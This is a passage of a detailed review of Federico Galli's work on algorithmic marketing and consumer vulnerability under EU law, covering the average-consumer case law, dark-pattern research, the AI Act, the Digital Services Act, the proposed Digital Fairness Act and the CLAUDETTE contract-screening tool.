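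Universal vulnerability may also make the law less predictable. Companies can identify children more easily than they can tell which adults are tired. Galli concedes that clear categories serve legal certainty. His focus on exploitation helps somewhat, because a company can check what its software is designed to maximise, but he doesn't say exactly where exploitation begins. Norbert Reich, a German scholar of consumer law, would distinguish vulnerability from consumers' general weakness in dealing with traders. That weakness is the reason consumer law exists, so it's unclear what calling everyone vulnerable adds.

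Galli has a better answer to the worry that the law would excuse careless choices. If courts look for exploitation by the trader, a runner who carelessly ignores a clearly displayed price can't complain that the sale was unfair unless the shop did something to distract her.

### How the Court's average consumer changed

The Court of Justice has also become somewhat more realistic about the average consumer. In *Teekanne* (2015), a German company sold fruit tea in a packet with pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers and a seal promising only natural ingredients. The tea contained no raspberry, vanilla or flavouring made from them, and the ingredients list correctly left them out. Earlier cases suggested that a careful shopper would read the list. The Court held that even a correct and complete list may fail to dispel a false impression created by the rest of the packet.

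Galli sees the judgment as opening the law to behavioural science, but it supports that reading only modestly, because the case was about food labelling rules and a picture of a raspberry can mislead even a perfectly rational person.

The Court addressed the question more directly in *Compass Banca*, decided on 14 November 2024, three years after the thesis. An Italian lender had offered customers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance policy. According to the blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), this was the first time the Court had elaborated on who the average consumer is. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary on a legal website, reports the Court's answer that a reasonably well-informed person's ability to decide may still be impaired. Courts may take cognitive biases into account, but the mere risk of a bias does not prove material distortion.

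Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) call the judgment a "cautious update" in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*. The Court also kept a lower limit. Luzak (2025) notes in *European "consumer" notion* that a practice is not prohibited if it would mislead only a very credulous or naïve consumer.

The judgment matters to Galli's argument because it makes Article 5(3) less important. An authority can now argue that a late-night offer exploits a bias of the average consumer, without first showing that the runner belongs to a vulnerable group. But it still has to show that the offer was likely to distort her decision, and a general finding that tired people buy impulsively would not be enough.

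### Do vulnerable consumers fare much worse?

Galli sat on the expert group for the European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2022). The study covered personalised manipulation and dark patterns, which are designs that steer or trick people into decisions they didn't intend. Researchers posing as customers checked the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers and found at least one dark pattern on 97% of them. The most common were hidden or less prominent information, preselected options, nagging, difficult cancellation and forced registration. The 97% figure shows how widespread such designs are, but it is a poor measure of harm because a site with a single pre-ticked box counts the same as one that makes it nearly impossible to cancel.

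Experiments are more useful for deciding who needs protection. Economists compared attentive participants with participants made vulnerable by their situation and found that dark patterns had marked effects on both groups. In an online experiment on data protection choices, three dark patterns made people 6 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently than a placebo design did. A transparency remedy did not reduce the effect. This supports Galli's view that giving people more information is often not enough.

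Amit Zac and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*. They found strong evidence that people in all groups are susceptible, and only weak evidence that income, education or age makes much difference. However, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) warns that consumers in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to come to harm, for example through subscription traps and pressure selling.

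Both can be right, because being easily influenced is different from being badly hurt. Suppose two people are equally likely to fall for a subscription trap that costs 20 euros a month. One may hardly notice the money, while the other misses a rent payment. The British legal scholar Peter Cartwright calls this greater exposure to harm impact vulnerability. Banning the trap would protect both people, which favours Galli's approach, but Cole is right that the law still needs a way to identify who suffers most.

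### Vulnerability in the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, refers to vulnerability much more often than the Directive does. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, count 19 mentions, seven of them in binding provisions, and no definition. They find that the meaning changes from one article to another:

- Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.
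- Article 7 treats vulnerability as an imbalance of power between a person and the organisation using the system. The Commission may consider this when it revises the list of high-risk uses, but the article gives the person no direct protection.
- Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider harm to minors and other vulnerable groups, including harm that nobody intended.
- Article 15 uses the word in the engineer's sense, for a weakness in the system that an attacker could exploit.

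The ban in Article 5 leaves open whether a system must have detected a person's weakness to exploit it. Galli and Novelli contrast two cases. Advertising software that identifies people in financial trouble and bombards them with payday loan offers clearly exploits that information. Software that recommends expensive medical treatment regardless of who can afford it may do poor people as much damage, but it uses no information about their poverty.

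They find one meaning missing, which is vulnerability that arises from interaction between people and AI systems. Galli, who wrote this part of the paper, argues that all such interaction involves some vulnerability, but that the degree depends on the system's purpose, setting, autonomy, way of communicating and appearance. This improves on the thesis, because a regulator can inspect those features and compare systems. Dada (2024), in *Vulnerabilità. Note sul concetto nell'AI Act*, likewise finds that the Act mostly connects vulnerability with particular people and almost never treats it as universal.

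The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but Galli doubts that this is enough. He cites a 2019 experiment in which undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers, but telling customers beforehand that they would be talking to a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. The result suggests that disclosure can matter a great deal, but it also gives sellers a strong reason to make the notice easy to miss. Customers who now talk to chatbots every day may react less strongly to disclosure.

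Galli proposes to fill the gap by reading "specific social situation" in Article 5 to include an interaction with an AI system. Sociologists use "social situation" for an encounter in which people have roles, goals and rules, and a conversation with a digital adviser has all of these. The reading is clever but strained, because the Act's examples are people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, which suggests that the phrase refers to a person's place in society. If every conversation with an AI system counted, the word "specific" would exclude very little. Even on Galli's reading, the ban would apply only where significant harm was at least reasonably likely, so it would probably not help Alice, who lost only a week's pocket money.

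## Remedies: legal duties and automated enforcement

Galli spends much more of his thesis on the law's problems than on remedies, most of which he covers in two pages of the conclusion, leaving the details to further study. He suggests new blacklist entries, a stricter standard of professional diligence, and a duty on traders to check their systems for manipulation in advance. He also suggests that traders might have to prove that they acted fairly. Elsewhere in the thesis, he cautiously welcomes the EU's usual remedy of making traders disclose more.

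### What traders have to disclose

Directive 2019/2161, which has applied since May 2022, added three disclosure rules for online selling:

- A site that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must explain the main parameters that determine the ranking, and their relative importance.
- A trader must disclose any paid advertisement in its search results and any payment for a higher place. Hiding this is on the blacklist.
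- A trader that uses automated decision-making to personalise a price must tell the customer so before she buys.

Galli treats the second rule as repeating the first, but a site could describe its ranking accurately in general terms and still fail to mark paid results.

All three rules require fairly little disclosure. The notice about a personalised price need not mention what other customers pay or which data raised the price. The ranking notice is a general description, the same for every visitor, and the site can keep its algorithm secret. (In one sentence of the thesis Galli writes the opposite, evidently because the word "not" is missing.) The ranking rule doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own stock, or to recommendations that appear without a search.

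Some evidence supports telling people more. Galli cites an experiment for the European Commission in which fewer than half the participants correctly identified targeted advertisements and personalised rankings. He would also use the existing ban on misleading omissions against privacy policies that explain data use with phrases such as "marketing purposes". He found a similar omission on the page where Google sold its Nest speaker. Four sections described what the device could do, but none mentioned that it also gave companies a way to sell things to its owner.

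### Why information does not close the gap

Galli nevertheless doubts that disclosure can do much for consumers themselves. The trader has a technical advantage as well as an informational one, because it builds the page, tests it and can change it at any time. Galli adds that no consumer can understand such systems, so information "in any form" cannot remedy the imbalance.

Galli's point about control is stronger than his point about understanding. Suppose the shoe shop told the runner in one plain sentence that it sends her offers at midnight because she buys more then. She would understand, but she still couldn't move the offer to noon, and the software might try something else tomorrow. However, she might close the page and go to bed, so "in any form" is too strong. A short notice also put off most buyers in the chatbot experiment that Galli later cited.

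Galli values disclosure more for its use to watchdogs than for its use to customers. Consumer groups, academics and competitors can study a ranking notice even if no customer reads it, and competitors' complaints start a substantial part of the enforcement in this field. Authorities can also hold a trader to its notice. If a trader says it ranks products by price and customer ratings, but tests show that it puts the most profitable ones first, an authority can treat the notice as a false statement.

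Galli expects the objection that such notices could run to hundreds of pages. In a footnote, he answers that authorities and civil society are acquiring software to screen legal documents. He promises to return to this in "the chapter on enforcement", but the thesis has no such chapter. The London law bookseller Wildy lists "Redress" as the book's last chapter, but its list seems to come from an early plan, because the published book has different chapters.

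### Giving professional diligence some content

An early draft of the Directive measured traders against "normal market practices". Critics objected that this would turn the industry's habits into the legal standard, so the final text refers to honest practice and good faith. Courts therefore have to decide how traders ought to behave, with little help from the industry. The advertising code of the International Chamber of Commerce tells marketers not to exploit misfortune or play on fear without good reason, but it is voluntary. Google joined the European alliance of advertising self-regulators only in October 2020, as its first purely digital member. Galli reports the legal scholar Charlotte Pavillon's objection that the Directive may discourage companies from adopting codes at all. A trader that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it may be guilty of a misleading practice, even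 where the code is stricter than the law.

Galli builds his proposal on the work of Jan Trzaskowski, a Danish legal scholar, who argues that a professional trader should not use what it knows about consumers to harm them. On this view, a court could presume that a trader breaches professional diligence if it uses emotional information in a way it should know is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. As evidence of what consumers expect, Galli cites a British survey in which half the respondents rejected emotion-detecting technologies in any form and another third accepted them only if they did not identify anyone.

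The proposal's weakness is that it defines carelessness by the likely distortion, so an authority would still have to prove what Galli considers almost impossible to prove for algorithmic marketing. Diligence would add more if it were defined independently of distortion. For example, a court might expect a shop to find out why one version of its page sells better before showing it to everyone, and to keep the results. Even then, the general clause would also require proof of material distortion.

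Galli's idea of reversing the burden of proof would matter most here. Courts can already require traders to prove their factual claims, such as that a shoe's sole lasts 1,000 kilometres. Galli would extend this to fairness in "algorithmic environments". That seems reasonable for a large company that holds all the test results, but less so for a small shop that rents its software and has never seen them. Galli doesn't say what would count as proof. A trader couldn't show that its advertising changes nobody's decisions, but it might be able to show that its sales don't depend on reaching people when they are tired or anxious.

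### What a blacklist can name

Galli wants to add entries to the blacklist for practices that steer behaviour. Blacklisted practices are banned without proof of distortion. The new entries would join the existing ones about false or missing information, and he would involve companies in drafting them. In 2021 he hoped the review of the Directive planned for 2022 would take this up.

The method works best for tricks that an inspector can recognise on a screen, such as a countdown clock that restarts whenever the page reloads. The midnight offer looks like any other offer and is objectionable because of the data behind it. Legislators could ban sellers from timing offers by signs of fatigue, but an inspector couldn't detect a breach from the page. And because the software keeps optimising for sales, it may replace a banned design with an unlisted one that works in much the same way.

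### Checking the design in advance

Galli's most ambitious remedy is a duty to provide fair decision-making environments. He models it on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under the GDPR, before a company processes data in a way likely to put people at high risk, it must describe its plans, assess whether the processing is necessary, identify the risks and choose measures to reduce them. If the risk remains high, it must consult the data protection authority. Galli would require marketers to take similar precautions against manipulation, on the assumption that all consumers have weaknesses.

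For the shoe shop, the assessment could begin with what its software maximises. If the goal is clicks within the hour, the shop should expect the software to start using time pressure. The shop could choose a different goal, such as purchases that customers keep, or prevent the software from using the time of day. These choices affect every later version of the page, so this remedy works better than a blacklist for software that keeps changing. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2023) similarly asked for a general principle of "fairness by design".

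The main drawback is that the company assesses itself. The GDPR doesn't generally require it to publish the result, and a company that profits from impulsive purchases has little reason to look hard for evidence of them. An assessment also describes the system only as it was on the day of writing. A company running 10,000 experiments a year couldn't assess each one separately, so it would have to set limits for the whole programme and then check whether the software kept within them. Galli leaves open who would review the assessments and what would happen to a company that did them badly.

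### Consent to targeted advertising

In Galli's view, the GDPR did not settle the matter, because it also made algorithmic marketing easier by giving companies lawful grounds for using personal data. Consent is one of the most important of these grounds. Galli's CV (2026) lists several later works on the subject, starting with *Regulating targeted and behavioural advertising in digital services*, a 2021 study for the European Parliament written with Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia. The study discussed ways to improve the quality of consent and to restrict the uses of data that consent can justify. The three returned to the question in a 2022 article, *Consent to Targeted Advertising*.

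These two approaches lead to quite different laws. Improving consent means making requests clearer and making it as easy to refuse as to accept. That helps someone who knows what she is agreeing to, but a runner who clicks "accept" in March cannot know that by October the software will have inferred when she buys on impulse. A restriction protects her better because it applies whether or not she consents, but it also prevents her from accepting a deal she might have wanted.

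In the title of a 2024 book chapter, Galli and Galileo Sartor called the relation between the GDPR and behavioural advertising a "mismatch". The title of Galli's 2026 chapter for a handbook of advertising law, *Individual Autonomy in AdTech*, again emphasises the subject of his thesis.

### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU has since legislated on several of these points, including in the AI Act, a statute that Galli's thesis had said would never exist. Besides the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban has applied since February 2025 and has the same two conditions, material distortion and likely significant harm. An authority would therefore face the problem of proof that Galli identified, and would also have to show that significant harm was likely. The Act's preamble adds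 that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban is very unlikely to cover an advert that leads someone to buy running shoes at midnight.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 is more relevant to everyday marketing, but its main rules on the subject cover only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. Article 25 forbids platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. It excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR, so it adds little in consumer marketing.

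Article 26 has more effect. It bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions, even if the user consents. If Facebook chose the leather jacket for Alice because her reading suggested depression, she would have a good argument that it had used health data. If it knew only that she was nervous about a party, she probably couldn't argue that it had used sensitive data, because the list doesn't include moods. Article 28 also forbids advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, but Alice is 18.

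Sposini argues that EU law fails to deal effectively with digital vulnerability, even after the Digital Services Act. Duivenvoorde (2023), in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Personalised Marketing*, similarly calls that Act, the AI Act and the 2019 disclosure rules "only a partial solution".

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a much larger reform, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on 11 November. It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and move its main rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the text may change considerably.

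Article 10 would ban traders from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban covers every trader with an online interface, so it would apply to the shoe shop. A breach would automatically count as unfair, so an authority would no longer have to prove a lack of professional diligence. But the word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation is one kind of material distortion, in which case Galli's main difficulty would remain.

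The proposal comes closest to what Galli wants in its changes to the blacklist. It would add ten deceptive designs to the list, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways to refuse. The Commission could add further digital practices without new legislation, making it easier for the law to keep up with new tricks. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and would extend it to the whole blacklist, including practices in ordinary shops. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether the Commission may create outright bans in this way, because EU law reserves the essential elements of an act for the legislature.

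The proposal would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" to the traditional traits that make a consumer vulnerable. Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. But the gravity requirement would probably exclude a tired runner, and the proposal falls well short of Galli's view that vulnerability is the norm.

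The rules on personalisation are also narrower than they might have been. Traders could not use sensitive data to target advertisements, or use profiling to target people they were reasonably certain were minors. They also could not personalise prices in ways likely to harm people they knew to be minors or vulnerable. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising doesn't contain one. Such a ban would have matched Galli's argument most closely.

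The proposal is less strict about features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, than about deceptive designs. Companies would mostly have to let users switch these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves the work to users and may repeat the experience of cookie banners. She reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Her objection is close to Galli's point about technical power, because the company decides where to put the switch and can test which position leads the fewest people to use it. An article against circumvention would forbid designs that undermine the new rules, but enforcing it would depend on someone detecting those designs.

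The proposal and a related regulation would also change enforcement by letting the Commission itself investigate infringements that affect much of the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. These powers are a serious threat to a large platform, but they do less to help regulators find out what a company's software is doing.

### CLAUDETTE and the automatic reading of contracts

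CLAUDETTE automates the reading of long contracts, which is one part of a watchdog's work. It began at the European University Institute in Florence under Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz and Giovanni Sartor. Its original version was based on the EU directive on unfair contract terms, which is separate from the one on commercial practices.

Marco Lippi and colleagues described the system in 2019. Lawyers first searched the terms of service of 50 online companies, about 12,000 sentences in all, for eight kinds of clause. These included clauses that let the company change the contract on its own, end it or remove a user's content, and clauses that limit its liability or send disputes to a distant court or to arbitration. The lawyers graded each clause as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair, and about 1,000 sentences fell into the last two grades.

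The researchers then trained several classifiers to recognise such sentences from their words and grammar, and combined the classifiers' votes. They tested the system on contracts not used in training. When a user pastes in a contract, the system marks the suspicious sentences and sorts them by type. For example, it would mark "we may amend these terms at any time without notice" as a potentially unfair power to change the contract.

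The best version found about 80% of the sentences that the lawyers had marked, and roughly 83% of its warnings were correct. An average contract in the set had about 20 such sentences, so the software would miss about four and raise three or four false alarms. That is accurate enough to help a consumer group decide where to look first, but a lawyer still has to decide whether a clause is unfair. Researchers later extended the method to privacy policies and to contracts in other languages, and built versions that give a reason for each warning. General language models can now read a contract without such training, although lawyers' labels remain useful for checking their answers.

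Galli had a small part in this work. His CV lists a contribution to CLAUDETTE from October to December 2019, while he was writing his thesis and after Lippi and colleagues had published their main results. He worked on CompuLaw, which Sartor led at Bologna, from November 2022 to April 2026, after the book had come out.

His more recent research applies software to legislation. In a 2025 conference paper, Thiago Dal Pont, Galli and two colleagues extracted legal obligations from the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. In a 2026 article, the same four used language models and knowledge graphs to analyse the obligations in the AI Act. A knowledge graph stores information as a network of links, so it can connect a duty with the company that must perform it and the event that triggers it. This could help a company find all its duties across several long statutes. It is less helpful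 with a standard such as professional diligence, because the difficulty lies in applying the standard rather than finding it.

### What the software cannot see

All these tools analyze texts that are the same for everyone. Software could check whether a marketplace has published a ranking notice and whether the notice names any parameters, but it couldn't verify from the notice that the marketplace ranks products that way. The midnight offer, the rearranged page and the picture of the burgled house may not appear in any contract or policy.

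To detect personalised treatment, an authority has to compare what different people see. It can create test customers with different histories and have them visit the same online shop at different times of day. Test customers lack the years of data a shop may hold on a real customer, so researchers also ask real users to share records of what they saw. Both methods can show that two people saw different pages, but they seldom show why.

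The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public archive of advertisements that includes the main criteria used for targeting. These platforms must also give approved researchers access to some of their internal data. The shoe shop has no such duties. An authority that wants to know why the runner got her offer at midnight can order the shop to hand over its data and test results, but it would first need some reason to suspect the shop.
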